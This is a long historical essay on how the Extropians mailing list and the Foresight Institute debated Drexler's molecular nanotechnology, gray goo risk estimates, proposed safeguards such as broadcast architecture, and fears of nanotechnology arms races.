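# Nanotechnology debates on the Extropians mailing list and the Foresight Institute

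## Drexler's nanotechnology and the two groups that discussed it

The Extropians mailing list, which opened in 1991, was an email forum for people who expected science and technology to remove most limits on human life, including ageing and death. Over the next decade, its members argued at length about molecular nanotechnology, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler's proposal to use molecular machines to build things with atomic precision. They repeatedly asked whether the technology could destroy humanity, either through self-copying machines that ran out of control ("gray goo") or through war. Many members also had ties to the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit organisation that Drexler co-founded in 1986, and a few later argued about the dangers of advanced AI.

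### What an assembler would do

Drexler came to nanotechnology through an interest in space colonies. As an MIT student he worked for Gerard O'Neill, the Princeton physicist who designed them, and shared O'Neill's dislike of the 1970s talk about limits to growth, the historian Patrick McCray recounts in *California Dreamin’*. In a 1981 paper, Drexler argued that chemists who could design proteins could make molecular devices, use those to build better machines, and eventually make materials and devices to complex atomic specifications. *Engines of Creation* (1986) presented the idea to general readers.

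The central device is the assembler, a proposed molecular machine that builds structures by positioning reactive molecules under programmed control. Ordinary chemists mix molecules and let them collide at random, and chip makers carve down a larger piece of material. An assembler would work more like a robot arm in a factory. It would take a reactive fragment from a supply, hold it at a chosen spot on the workpiece until a bond formed, and go back for the next one. On his home page, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, Drexler's best-known ally, describes the hardware as molecular arms or platforms that place single atoms or small clusters under a program's control.

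A single assembler would be nearly useless. A gram of carbon holds about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a machine placing a million atoms a second (an illustrative speed) would need about 1.6 billion years to build a one-gram object. Useful output would take trillions of machines, and the easiest way to get them is to have each machine build more. If every assembler copied itself once an hour, the number of machines would double hourly, and one machine would become 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, after forty hours. Together, they could then build the one-gram object in about half a day.

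An assembler is itself an object with a definite arrangement of atoms, so a machine that can build nearly any such object can build another assembler, given instructions, energy and raw material. Merkle made self-copying central to the economic case for assemblers, arguing that once somebody has built one system that makes both copies of itself and useful products, further systems and their products should cost very little. But self-copying is not the only way to produce in bulk. Merkle's home page mentions an alternative, convergent assembly, in which machines join small parts into larger ones in stages.

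*Nanosystems* (1992) makes the technical case for Drexler's nanotechnology. The EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* describes it as a graduate-level survey that grew out of Drexler's MIT doctoral thesis. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson, a contributor to the Extropians' magazine, called it Drexler's best book. Drexler called his method exploratory engineering, which meant working out what known physical law permits before anyone has the tools to build it. According to McCray, the Association of American Publishers gave *Nanosystems* its 1992 prize in computer science rather than chemistry or engineering, which suggests that the book drew readers from computing.

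Chemists were mostly unconvinced. George Whitesides of Harvard told MIT Technology Review for *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) that enthusiasm for most of these ideas had, if anything, declined as real expertise grew. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a sympathiser, wrote in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning. Both statements can be true, because a design that nobody can yet test is hard to confirm or refute. Merkle still describes such systems as theoretical.

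### The Foresight Institute and the Extropy Institute

Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife and also an MIT graduate, moved to Silicon Valley in 1985 and founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto a year later. Bostrom describes its purpose as preparing the world for nanotechnology and working towards its safe implementation. Its first recruits came from the pro-space movement, especially the L5 Society, which campaigned for O'Neill's space colonies. Programmers followed, and McCray names John Walker of Autodesk and Mitch Kapor of Lotus among the early donors from the software industry. The first conference, in October 1989, drew about 150 people. About 300 registered for the November 1998 conference, more than 120 of them from academic or government laboratories, and a Nobel laureate in physics gave the keynote.

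Foresight's politics are less clear than its purpose. McCray places it in a Californian milieu with strong libertarian leanings, and in 1998 Foresight advertised a talk by Drexler at a conference sponsored by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. But Peterson had a long-standing interest in the environment, and she spoke on "Radical High-tech Environmentalism" at Foresight's 1997 gathering.

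Max More, a British-born philosopher who had changed his surname from O'Connor to signal constant self-improvement, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with a fellow graduate student who wrote as T. O. Morrow. The mailing list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002). More set out the institute's creed in *The Extropian Principles*, which he posted to the list in July 1996. He named five commitments: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and "spontaneous order", meaning free markets and voluntary arrangements instead of central control. *Engines of Creation* is among the first ten books on his reading list, and *Nanosystems* appears further down.

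This creed was an awkward basis for discussing extinction. More condemned "apocalyptic environmentalism" for its doomsday predictions and rejected coercion even for the public good, but most defences against a machine that could wreck the planet seem to need somebody with the power to enforce them. He also favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", which left some room for precautions. Members largely shared his politics. In a poll of early 2002 that Hughes cites, 56% of respondents called themselves libertarian or anarchist, more than 80% were male and over half were under thirty. Hughes, a critic from the democratic left, also said that list members generally dismissed talk of catastrophe, treating the dangers as easily remedied or worth the reward. His claim can be checked against the list's threads on gray goo.

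### People in both circles

Some of the overlap predates both organisations. Keith Henson co-founded the L5 Society, in which Drexler and Peterson had also been active, and later wrote for *Extropy*. Reboil's wiki page *Extropy* lists two pieces by Merkle in the magazine, one on uploading a mind into a computer and the other a report on a nanotechnology conference. Drexler took part in a printed forum on "Nanarchy", the idea of automated police and defence systems, with Hanson and the cryptographers Hal Finney and Nick Szabo. J. Storrs Hall, the magazine's most frequent nanotechnology writer, reviewed *Nanosystems* there. The Foresight Institute's *Announcements for May 29-31, 1998, Senior Associate Gathering* (1998) lists Hall as a speaker for the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, Foresight's research affiliate.

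The Extropy Institute held its first conference, Extro 1, in Sunnyvale on 30 April and 1 May 1994. Hughes records that the robotics researcher Hans Moravec gave the keynote and that Drexler also spoke. On the eve of the meeting, Russell Whitaker's *(Fwd) PARTY* (1994) invited "Extropians, cypherpunks, and other fellow travellers" to a house in Cupertino. Cypherpunks campaigned for privacy through cryptography. A Russell Whitaker, presumably the same man, helped present Foresight's web project at its gathering three years later.

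That gathering, held in Palo Alto from 2 to 4 May 1997, is the clearest link between Foresight and the list. On 29 April, in *for any Extropy lists/newsgroups*, Peterson (1997) urged readers to register at once because a supposedly minor event had grown, and Marvin Minsky, the MIT pioneer of artificial intelligence, was coming to speak. The invitation is in the list's archive under her own name. The programme is preserved in Peterson (1997), *Archive of Announcements for May 2-4, 1997, Senior Associate Gathering*. Drexler gave a progress report, and Merkle gave "The View from PARC", PARC being his employer's research centre. Dave Krieger, who conducted many of *Extropy*'s interviews, spoke on "Technolibertarianism".

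The Extropians also scheduled speakers from Foresight for their own conference that summer. Two days before Peterson's message, More (1997) had announced Drexler as keynote speaker of Extro 3, in San Jose on 9 and 10 August, and Peterson as a speaker on the future of the environment. A later notice by Chislenko (1997), *EXTRO-3*, openly identified Drexler as chairman of the Foresight Institute.

*my EXTRO 3 perspective* (Forrest Bishop, 1997) describes how the two groups mixed in person. Bishop, an attendee, wrote it from memory two days after the weekend and regretted having kept no notes. He had lunch with Drexler, Merkle and others on Saturday, and with Drexler, Merkle and Peterson on Sunday. On Sunday he asked Drexler whether he had heard the word "Drextech"; Drexler apparently had not, and did not warm to it. In the same conversation they discussed objections from Richard Smalley, a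 Nobel laureate in chemistry, and Eugene Leitl, a regular on the list. Drexler shared neither man's doubts. Merkle told Bishop that his paper had been accepted, or at least not rejected, for Foresight's next conference.

Merkle linked the two groups more closely than anyone else. He had co-invented public-key cryptography in the 1970s and by the 1990s was working on computational nanotechnology at Xerox PARC. He chaired Foresight's fourth and fifth conferences and won its Feynman Prize for theory in 1998. MIT Technology Review described him in 1999 as a director of Foresight. He and his wife joined Alcor, a cryonics organisation, in 1989, and he has been one of its directors since May 1998. His home page lists "extropians" among his other interests.

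Cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of later revival, was probably the strongest personal tie. Freezing damages tissue, and for years advocates of cryonics could not explain how anyone would repair it, until Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* that molecular machines could mend cells. Merkle's *Nanotechnology and Medicine* (1996) presented cryonics as the way to give today's patients access to future medicine. More had been a cryonics pioneer in England, and Drexler sat on Alcor's scientific advisory board. Alcor members wear bracelets so that hospitals know whom to call, and Bishop counted it a highlight of Extro 3 that Drexler and Minsky finally got theirs after years of prodding by friends. People who had made such arrangements were counting on nanotechnology to bring them back, which probably affected how they heard proposals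 to stop it.

### Quoted more often than heard

Later writers sometimes count Drexler as an Extropian. The EA Forum post *a double feature on the extropians*, for example, describes the Extropians as an online group and names him among its prominent members. The list's surviving record suggests a looser connection, since Drexler and Merkle appear in its nanotechnology threads mostly as people whom others quote, meet and argue about. Butler (2001), in *Repost from Foresight re nt hazards*, copied in a passage in which Merkle warned against reassuring the public with bad arguments that self-replicating machines are impossible. Finney (2000), in *Re: Paths to nanotech*, reported meeting Merkle briefly at a cryptography conference and finding him friendly. Finney also told the list that many of its members knew Merkle, which he probably would not have needed to say if Merkle had posted there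 regularly.

In September 2001 one member described the list as a forum for people interested in the work of "the Kurzweils, Minskys, Merkles, Drexlers". Another answered that, except for Minsky, they were neither contributors nor serious thinkers and belonged with the bad science fiction writers. *Re: Herding Extropycats*, a reply by Gracchus (2001), preserves the exchange. "Contributors" might mean contributors to the list or to knowledge. The first description fits either way, because Drexler and Merkle supplied much of the list's subject matter even though other people wrote most of the messages.

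This holds only from July 1996, when the public archive begins. Before that the list was for paying members, who were not allowed to copy posts to outsiders, as Harvey Newstrom explained to Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria when he heard that nobody had archived the early years. Newstrom may have overstated the loss, since More (1996) had said in *Extropians list archives* that August that he held almost all the old posts and would welcome volunteers to seek the writers' permission to release them. It therefore remains unknown whether Drexler or Merkle wrote to the list in its first five years.

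### Where the groups parted

Foresight restricted attendance at its gatherings. The May 1997 gathering cost $95 and was open only to Senior Associates, who pledged at least $250 a year for five years. Peterson's terms were "off-the-record; no press coverage". This rule did not hold every year, since Vetter (1994) had posted a long public summary of an earlier gathering in *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering*. After 1996, anyone could read the Extropians list, where people argued more harshly. Hughes writes of "vituperative attacks" on divergent views and of women who left over the style of argument.

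Foresight also wanted to involve working scientists, and in 1999 it held a workshop in Monterey that drafted safety guidelines for the field. MIT Technology Review reported that the institute's connection to cryonics had tainted it among mainstream researchers. Drexler made this worse at the 1998 conference, where he harshly attacked his critics over lunch and called the absence of cryonics from national health policy a "national disgrace". List members were somewhat pessimistic. One contributor to *Re: Nature defines transhumanist* (2000) expected academics to find a way of putting the "disreputable origin of their field behind them". Butler (2002), in *"Drexlerian" as an epithet*, thought the self-replicating assembler had become a burden to Drexler, and wondered whether advocates should tacitly drop it when dealing with people who shared only their short-term goals.

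The list had no such audience to protect, so its doubters could be blunt. Leitl wanted the technology to work, but in November 1998, in *Re: NANO: Skeptical MIT Tech Review Interview* (Leitl 1998), he reduced Drexler's claim to a device that can copy itself in under an hour by mechanosynthesis (mechanically guided chemical reactions). He wrote that nobody could say whether such a device could exist, because nobody had produced a detailed blueprint to simulate, a developed theory of the reactions, or even a list of the structures the device would have to make. He called the web discussion of nanotechnology "simply not a science" and told everyone to go back to the lab.

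Leitl was replying to Peter McCluskey, who had said that enthusiasts could hardly be deaf to criticism when they gave such respect to people worried about gray goo. Leitl had instead seen too much faith that designers could contain machines able to evolve. His two complaints are in tension, since the first leaves open whether a replicator can exist and the second assumes that it can and might escape. Both positions had defenders on the list, and some people held both.

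The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, declaring its mission essentially complete. Foresight is still running in 2026, based in San Francisco and led by Allison Duettmann. Besides nanotechnology, it now also covers biotechnology and longevity, neurotechnology, space, and AI. Its AI programme supports work on using AI for science and on making advanced AI safe. Foresight also runs a one-year fellowship, continues to award the Feynman Prizes, and has a programme on "existential hope", the search for futures worth aiming at.

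## Gray goo: the argument and the objections

Drexler himself described the danger in *Engines of Creation*. He wrote that artificial "plants" with leaves no better than solar cells could crowd out real ones, and that tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He thought a simple laboratory accident might start it. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas later took this passage as the starting point for *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000).

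The argument depends on four premises: that engineers can build replicators able to live in the wild, that these could outcompete living things, that their numbers would grow exponentially, and that nobody would stop them in time. Exponential growth is the easiest premise to grasp because Drexler worked through a simple example.

### Sixty-eight billion copies in ten hours

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's example of a replicator with several assembler arms, a reader for a tape of instructions, chemical processors and a simple computer. Drexler estimated the total at under 150 million atoms, then allowed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly how long a bacterium takes in good conditions.

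At one doubling every 1,000 seconds, a single machine would double 36 times in ten hours, producing 2³⁶, or about 68.7 billion, machines. They would still be hard to see. Each machine's billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg, so all the machines together would weigh little more than a milligram. After thirty more doublings, some 18 hours after the start, they would weigh more than a ton, which agrees with Drexler's "less than a day".

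Drexler's arithmetic is right, but it assumes a replicator floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals, where it never has to find raw materials or break down tough molecules like those in wood. Drexler noted that replicators need materials and energy, but the calculation limits neither. It also ignores waste heat, which matters a great deal once the machines weigh billions of tons, and it assumes that no copy ever breaks down, gets in another's way or is attacked. The example therefore gives the growth rate under ideal conditions, while most of the argument on the list was about what would happen in less favorable ones.

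### Whether anyone could build a replicator

Smalley, the chemist whose doubts Drexler had not shared at Extro 3, rejected the idea of an assembler altogether. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that because an assembler's fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit around the reaction site and too sticky to release the atoms they carried. If he was right, gray goo was impossible, and so was much of what the Extropians hoped for.

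Merkle had already warned against weak arguments for impossibility in the statement that Butler reposted that January, though he did not name Smalley. The technical question is still open. Researchers have used the tips of probe microscopes to move single atoms and form individual bonds, and living cells build proteins from coded instructions, so some kinds of controlled molecular assembly work. Nobody has built a general assembler, let alone one that copies itself.

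Billy Brown raised a more practical objection in late 1998, in reply to Yudkowsky, who wanted to build AI first, partly to prevent gray goo. Brown expected even a fairly specialised assembler to have more components than a space shuttle, so he thought human designers would advance in "baby steps" and no group would get far ahead of the others. Drexler's own figures lend the comparison some support. He allowed about a hundred atoms for each moving part, so a replicator of 150 million atoms would have about 1.5 million parts.

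The design bottleneck Brown described makes a surprise less likely, but it gives no permanent protection. Designers need to solve the design problem only once, and after that the machine copies itself. Brown limited his claim to the period before somebody solves it.

Butler (2001), in *Gray Goo discussion*, thought that enhanced biology was a much more likely danger than true gray goo because evolution has already solved self-replication for bacteria and viruses. He regarded true gray goo as far more difficult, though not impossible. He called an engineered organism that attacked animals "red goo", comparing it to every mammal catching Ebola, and one that attacked plants "green goo". His argument does not depend on assemblers, so Smalley's objection does not apply to it.

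### The Gooies thread

The Extropians list's fullest argument over gray goo began with a joke in a discussion of the Singularity, the expected point at which technology creates intelligence greater than human. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, posted on 5 April, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a new mailing list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. Lyle Burkhead, another Extropians list member, asked whether it was inevitable. Yudkowsky said it was not: "Eat the planet with grey goo, and no Singularity."

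Four days later, Burkhead's *LIST: the Gooies* (1999) announced a rival list for "Grey Gooians", who wanted to bring about the goo as fast as possible. Its topics would include AI programs "designed to be evil and uncontrollable". The post reuses whole sentences of Yudkowsky's with the nouns changed, including the ban on "futuristic debate", so its target is clear.

Mitchell Porter, who took the danger seriously, asked what was so fantastic about tiny artificial organisms that multiplied fast enough to threaten most life. Burkhead replied that anything that lives freely and copies itself is biological in a general sense, whatever its material. He expected this "hard life" to come in all sizes, with a niche for each species and predators and parasites evolving alongside it. He also objected to the assumption that the catastrophe would happen overnight. He had been trying to work out how to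 redesign his own cells, and thought that even the first steps would take decades. In a later post he added that bacteria do stop spreading, since any organism can eat only certain things, live only in certain places and grow only so fast.

Yudkowsky answered sarcastically, "I'm so glad to know that submarines will never outswim fish." Water resists both, but engineers can use materials and power sources that evolution never found. He also joked that no submarine-eating creatures keep the number of submarines down. He called "overnight" a straw man because the disaster could just as well come after a decade.

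Burkhead considered the submarine comparison a non sequitur, and it does leave out the abilities in dispute, since a submarine does not forage for its fuel or build other submarines. But he seemed not to notice how much he had already conceded. He accepted that hard life would have an advantage over soft life, and denied only that microscopic hard life would have an advantage over large hard life. Yudkowsky replied that he did not care how gooey the new ecosystem was. If the replicators could outcompete the cells that make up a rabbit, there would be no more rabbits, and the same went for people. A rich ecology of machines might well follow, as Burkhead predicted, but people would still be extinct.

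Damien Sullivan objected that tiny diamond machines are fine carbon dust, which ought to explode at a spark like the dust in a grain silo. He also said that diamond takes a good deal of energy to work, and asked what would power the goo. If it needed a decade to take over the world, he added, people would have a decade to fight it. Leitl answered that a shell of silicate or sapphire would not burn, that the fuel would be the carbon in living bodies and soil, and that a week or two seemed more likely than a decade.

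Freitas's later figures support Leitl on fuel. On land, living matter holds about ten times as much energy per square metre as a working day of sunshine delivers. But Burkhead's point about diet still holds for a replicator with a sapphire shell. Sapphire contains aluminium, which is plentiful in rock but almost absent from living things, so the replicator could not get all its materials from living matter, although it might get aluminium from the soil.

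The dispute over these details reflected a disagreement about how much doubt was acceptable. Leitl thought the threat was so large that even 99.99% certainty of safety was not enough. The world then had about six billion people, so a 0.01% chance of killing them all amounts to 600,000 expected deaths, not counting later generations. This also explains how Leitl could doubt Drexler's replicator and still fear it. But the same reasoning would justify alarm at any extinction scenario, however speculative, unless independent evidence supports the estimated probability.

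Yudkowsky wrote that people had been able to blast mountains into craters for fifty years, but that destroying the planet still took a deliberate and very expensive effort. He feared that a single laboratory would become able to do it by accident. Burkhead also charged that people who sincerely expected extinction would resort to violence against the researchers. Yudkowsky rejected this, saying that he confined himself to different methods.

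Greg Burch, a lawyer and vice president of the Extropy Institute, declined to judge gray goo itself, but said "pretty rigorous reasoning" had persuaded him that molecular technology could wreck a planet's ecology long before anyone built a general-purpose assembler. He pointed out that computer viruses cause havoc without anything like general intelligence, because they only need to be able to copy themselves. He withheld the details of his reasoning because he thought it irresponsible to give them in a public forum, so nobody on the list could check it.

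Freitas later published a milder example, which he credited to J. Storrs Hall. He thought the highest near-term risk might come from simple replicators that consumed one uniform, energy-rich material, such as the asphalt in roads or the rubber in tyres. Such a machine would be easier to design because it used only one material, and vehicles would spread it. It would ruin roads, but that is far less destruction than Burch had in mind.

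Hughes's charge that list members dismissed the risk of catastrophe does not fit this thread. Burkhead and Sullivan doubted the danger, but Yudkowsky, Leitl, Burch and Porter all took it seriously. Leitl asked for funding for "theoretical goo studies", arguing that no number of Foresight Institutes could control a large and busy field.

### Freitas's estimates of speed and heat

Freitas produced such a study a year later. He worked for Zyvex, a Texas nanotechnology company. In a comic sketch Yudkowsky wrote during the Gooies thread, Zyvex had caused the accident. Freitas thanked Merkle, Hall and Yudkowsky, among others, for comments on drafts. The Foresight Institute's *thinking about nanotech accidents* urged members to read the paper before the next Gathering.

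The smallest replicator Freitas considered plausible has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds. If these machines were spread evenly over the Earth and never overheated, they could turn all the carbon in living things into more of themselves in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. Freitas then worked through what would slow them down.

Distance limits how fast replicators could spread. Drifting on the wind at ten metres a second, they would need about a month to cover the planet from a single starting point, as in an accident, but only six hours from 10,000 points chosen by an attacker. Drexler's designs also use much more sulphur than living things or rocks contain, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. Burkhead was right that such limits exist, but the sulphur limit would stretch two hours of copying to only three or four days.

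Freitas's main argument was about heat. Following Drexler, he assumed that building each kilogram of replicator would release about 100 megajoules. The Earth radiates heat into space, and radiates more as it warms. In Freitas's simplified model, the surface would be at about 281 kelvin (8°C) without replicators, and at 300 kelvin (27°C) it would radiate about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts more than it received from the Sun. Replicators releasing heat faster than that would warm the surface further, and above the boiling point of water they would start to lose the wet chemistry they might depend on.

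The replicators would reach the 300-kelvin limit at a total mass of about 50 million tons, or 0.001% of all life. After that, their power would stay fixed, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. The last doubling would take about four months, and the last 17 would take about seven months in total. A slower population that warmed the Earth by only 4°C, near what Freitas took to be the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months. These limits apply only late in the process. By the same growth formula, an evenly spread population would reach the first 50 million tons in under two hours.

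*Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000) thanked Freitas for hard numbers but disputed his conclusion. The 20-month figure assumed that the goo would avoid notice while it consumed the world, and Finney asked, "Don't you think someone would notice?" He also thought 100 MJ per kilogram was far too wasteful, since Freitas's own figure for plants was 38. At 10 MJ, the seven-month figure would fall to about three weeks. Drexler and Merkle thought 0.1 MJ was possible in theory, and at that level Freitas's table implies less than six hours.

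Robert Bradbury, who had prepared the web version of the paper, replied that early nanotechnology would be less efficient than biology, which had improved over billions of years. He knew of no evidence that a machine could be both efficient and fast, since being that efficient requires slow, nearly reversible steps. His answer is good for early machines but weaker for mature ones, and he admitted that the paper did not separate the two.

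The seven months also look too long because they depend on biomass-eating replicators releasing more heat than their food contains, a problem neither man raised. Elsewhere in the paper, Freitas estimated that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, but his table of copying times implies that the last doubling alone would give off about five times as much. At 300 kelvin, the Earth could shed 10²³ joules in about three weeks. The heat limit therefore gives much less time than Freitas thought, even against the wasteful machines he had in mind.

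Finney also complained that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as easy. The paper proposed machines that would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year, an elaborate version of the active shield. Finney thought this would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that gray goo could destroy the world many times over before anyone built such a system. Bradbury answered that monitoring could begin with existing instruments for measuring heat and gases, and that wrecking a complicated machine takes less energy than making one. He thought that having 20 months instead of seven would hardly matter if defences were ready and would not help if they weren't.

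Yudkowsky sided with Finney. He doubted that replicators designed by an enemy would wait for defenders to catch them, and he expected more conventional weapons built with nanotechnology to arrive first. He also shared Finney's suspicion that Foresight had made a "political decision to downplay gray goo". Bradbury, who had no inside knowledge, thought it more likely that people there had come to believe the defences would work.

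Freitas's claim that every scenario allowed early detection is hardest to defend for what he called aerovores, airborne replicators that live on sunlight and the gases of the air. He calculated that if a single aerovore and its descendants copied themselves every 46 minutes, they would dim the Sun by 1% after 1.85 days and block it completely after two. That leaves about three and a half hours' warning, or perhaps half a day with much better dust monitors. He proposed launching a fleet of machines with fine nets from a million sites. The fleet would need about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once, but he still expected it to catch up, because the aerovores would stop multiplying exponentially once they had shaded each other.

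Finney found the nets unpromising and hoped that nobody could build the replicators. Freitas thought building them would be very difficult, because an aerovore would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Of the three machine parts he tabulated, the one with the highest share of these elements was 91% made of them.

Freitas agreed with the doubters about accidents. He wrote that a replicator able to eat every kind of living thing would take long, purposeful work to develop and was "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", although somebody trying to evolve artificial life might produce one. He recommended an immediate international moratorium on experiments with free-living artificial replicators, and satellite monitoring of the Earth for unexplained hot spots.

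Freitas found deliberate attacks harder to deal with. An attacker's machines could multiply quietly to some critical number, then stop copying and start destroying. They would not have to convert the biosphere into anything, so they might never produce the heat on which his warning times depended. He thought that once the destruction began, the defenders' only full advantage would be what they had prepared beforehand.

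## Safeguards, weapons and the case for giving the technology up

By 2000, people at Foresight were treating accidents and weapons as separate problems. The programme for that May's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) describes a session by Merkle on both. According to the programme, safe design would be enough to "effectively eliminate" accidental gray goo, but weapons would need countermeasures, prepared well in advance and perhaps partly in secret. Several people on the list came to make the same distinction, though they had less faith in the countermeasures.

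### Designing the accident out

The assembler in *Engines of Creation* carried its own plans, as a living cell does, but Merkle's broadcast architecture keeps them in a computer separate from the constructors. Freitas and Merkle adopted this design for their own proposed assembler. The computer, which can be large enough to sit on a bench, turns the plans into simple commands and sends each one to all the constructors at once. Drexler had suggested pulses of pressure as the signal. Each constructor has just enough machinery to turn a command into a movement, then waits for the next one. Given the right series of commands, it builds a second constructor, which can follow the same broadcast, so the number of constructors can still double.

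Only the constructor is copied, not the computer that broadcasts its instructions. If the constructor drifts out of range or somebody switches off the computer, its parts still work, but it has no stored instructions, so it cannot finish what it was building or reproduce. Freitas and Merkle call this "inherently safe", most clearly when the computer is large and under direct human control. The design would also appeal to manufacturers commercially, because the constructor is smaller and simpler and a new broadcast can switch it to a new product.

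Freitas and Merkle compare constructors to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins on instructions from the nucleus. The comparison also suggests two ways the design could fail. A cell can live in the wild because it carries its nucleus with it, so the design is safe only while the computer stays outside the replicating machine. A virus reproduces by giving a cell's ribosomes its own instructions, and constructors could be hijacked in the same way.

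In November 2000, Samantha Atkins (2000) told the list that what she had heard of the broadcast architecture seemed to have "pretty large holes", though she said she was no hacking expert. She did not say what the holes were, but a machine that carries out any instructions it can decode will also carry out forged ones. She also thought the design tended towards more centralised control of technology than she liked. This was a serious complaint on a largely libertarian list, because whoever ran the broadcast would decide what the machines could make. Letting fewer people send instructions makes forgery harder but concentrates control, so it is hard to meet both objections. She wanted "reasonable" safeguards and would not have delayed the technology much to perfect them.

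The broadcast architecture was one of many recommendations in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, which grew out of a workshop in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999. The twelve participants included Drexler, Merkle, Peterson, the Extropy Institute's Burch, law professor Glenn Reynolds, and Neil Jacobstein, chairman of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing.

The drafters modeled Foresight's rules on those that the US National Institutes of Health had issued for recombinant DNA almost 25 years earlier. Privately funded researchers did not have to follow the NIH rules, but they kept submitting their experiments for review. The drafters admitted that molecular machines would differ from engineered organisms as much as a 747 differs from a sparrow. Another difference is that biologists were already splicing genes when they accepted their rules, whereas nobody could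 yet build the machines that Foresight hoped to regulate.

The central principle was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could make the machines depend on broadcast instructions, or on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, and could also add an expiry date. The drafters also discouraged evolution, which had been Leitl's worry. In living things, a copying error usually leaves most of the plan intact, so an occasional mutant works and may spread. The drafters wanted any replicator that carried its own plan to keep it encrypted so that one error would scramble all of it and the mutant could not build anything.

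Everyone would have access to finished products unless the products threatened global security, but developers would have to accept the Guidelines before getting the means to make them. The drafters hoped for self-regulation at first, helped by cheaper insurance for companies that complied, and suggested that later versions might support legal penalties and random inspections. In *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), the Foresight Institute's June announcement, the head of Zyvex, Jim Von Ehr, wanted funding agencies, "even military ones", to demand a pledge of adherence. These measures suit people who are trying to avoid an accident, but somebody building a weapon would leave the safeguards out.

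Others in Foresight's circle had meanwhile come to think that gray goo would be hard to make. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) recalled being depressed for months after reading *Engines of Creation*, until people working on the problem found that gray goo was harder to design than they had first thought.

Drexler eventually argued that nobody needed to build self-replicating machines. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which argued that systems that do not replicate themselves could do molecular manufacturing more simply and efficiently. Drexler (2004) summarised their case for a general audience in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. He now pictured a desktop factory with a fan and small rubber feet, no more mobile than a printer. According to Foresight's revised Guidelines of that October, a tiny machine taken out of such a factory would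 be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. Manufacturers would therefore have no reason to do the difficult work of designing a runaway replicator.

Drexler (2008) writes in *No gooey nonsense* that the ideas behind the scare were already obsolete when *Nanosystems* came out in 1992. If so, the Gooies thread was about a design that Drexler, its inventor, had dropped seven years earlier. But Merkle had not dropped self-copying assemblers, since his 2004 book with Freitas proposes one under broadcast control.

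The 2004 argument is about incentives, and Drexler still accepted that physical law allows runaway replication. The argument offers little reassurance about anyone who wants a runaway replicator for its own sake. Drexler thought the chief danger was what people would choose to do with the technology amid economic and strategic competition. The factories he proposed could make that competition very fast, because manufacturing that grows exponentially can produce weapons as readily as anything else.

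### Active shields and the fear of nanowar

Drexler proposed an active shield to defend against replicators released anyway, by accident or on purpose. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, describes it as a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Defensive nanomachines would already be in place to recognise and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy thought the shield would itself be extremely dangerous, since nothing could rule out an autoimmune disease in which it attacked the living things it was meant to protect.

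Yudkowsky called active shields "a pipe dream" on 5 January 1999, after Billy Brown had assured him that Foresight took gray goo seriously. He allowed that shields might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but expected military replicators to beat them every time. He had also written in September 1997 that any attempt to set up such an immune system would probably provoke a first strike. A rival might well strike first, because a country that is safe from retaliation can attack whenever it likes.

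In January, Yudkowsky listed gray goo among the most likely ways for humanity to die, and he still feared it in the Gooies thread that April. By 27 November he had changed his mind, telling Spike Jones "I'm not worried about grey goo" because any half-sane designer should be able to avoid it. He now worried about nanowar. He had been reading about the two world wars, and was increasingly convinced that governments would develop the weapons and then use them.

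Yudkowsky wrote in January that the only "halfway sane" analysis he had seen was *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had prepared for Foresight's fifth conference in November 1997. In August of that year, Yudkowsky had already told the list that the stability of a world with a few nanotechnology powers would depend on the chance of a successful first strike, so Gubrud's paper probably gave him a fuller version of a view he already held.

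Gubrud argued that if arms factories can copy themselves, a country that starts one generation late has half as many weapons as its rival. He thought a generation might last only fifteen minutes, in which case an hour's delay would leave the country outnumbered sixteen to one. The gap would close once both sides ran short of materials and energy, perhaps within a day, but the leader could attack before then. Each government would know this and would be under pressure to start building before it had proof that the other had started.

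The fifteen-minute doubling time is a guess about mature machines, and Gubrud expected early ones to be slower. But the odds depend only on how many doublings a country misses. If the factories took a day to double, a country that started a week late would face odds of 128 to one.

Gubrud also expected striking first to become a greater advantage, especially at sea and in space, where rival forces would mingle. An aggressor could attack everywhere at once, but warnings of the attack could travel no faster than light. As the forces grew denser, each side would have less time to react.

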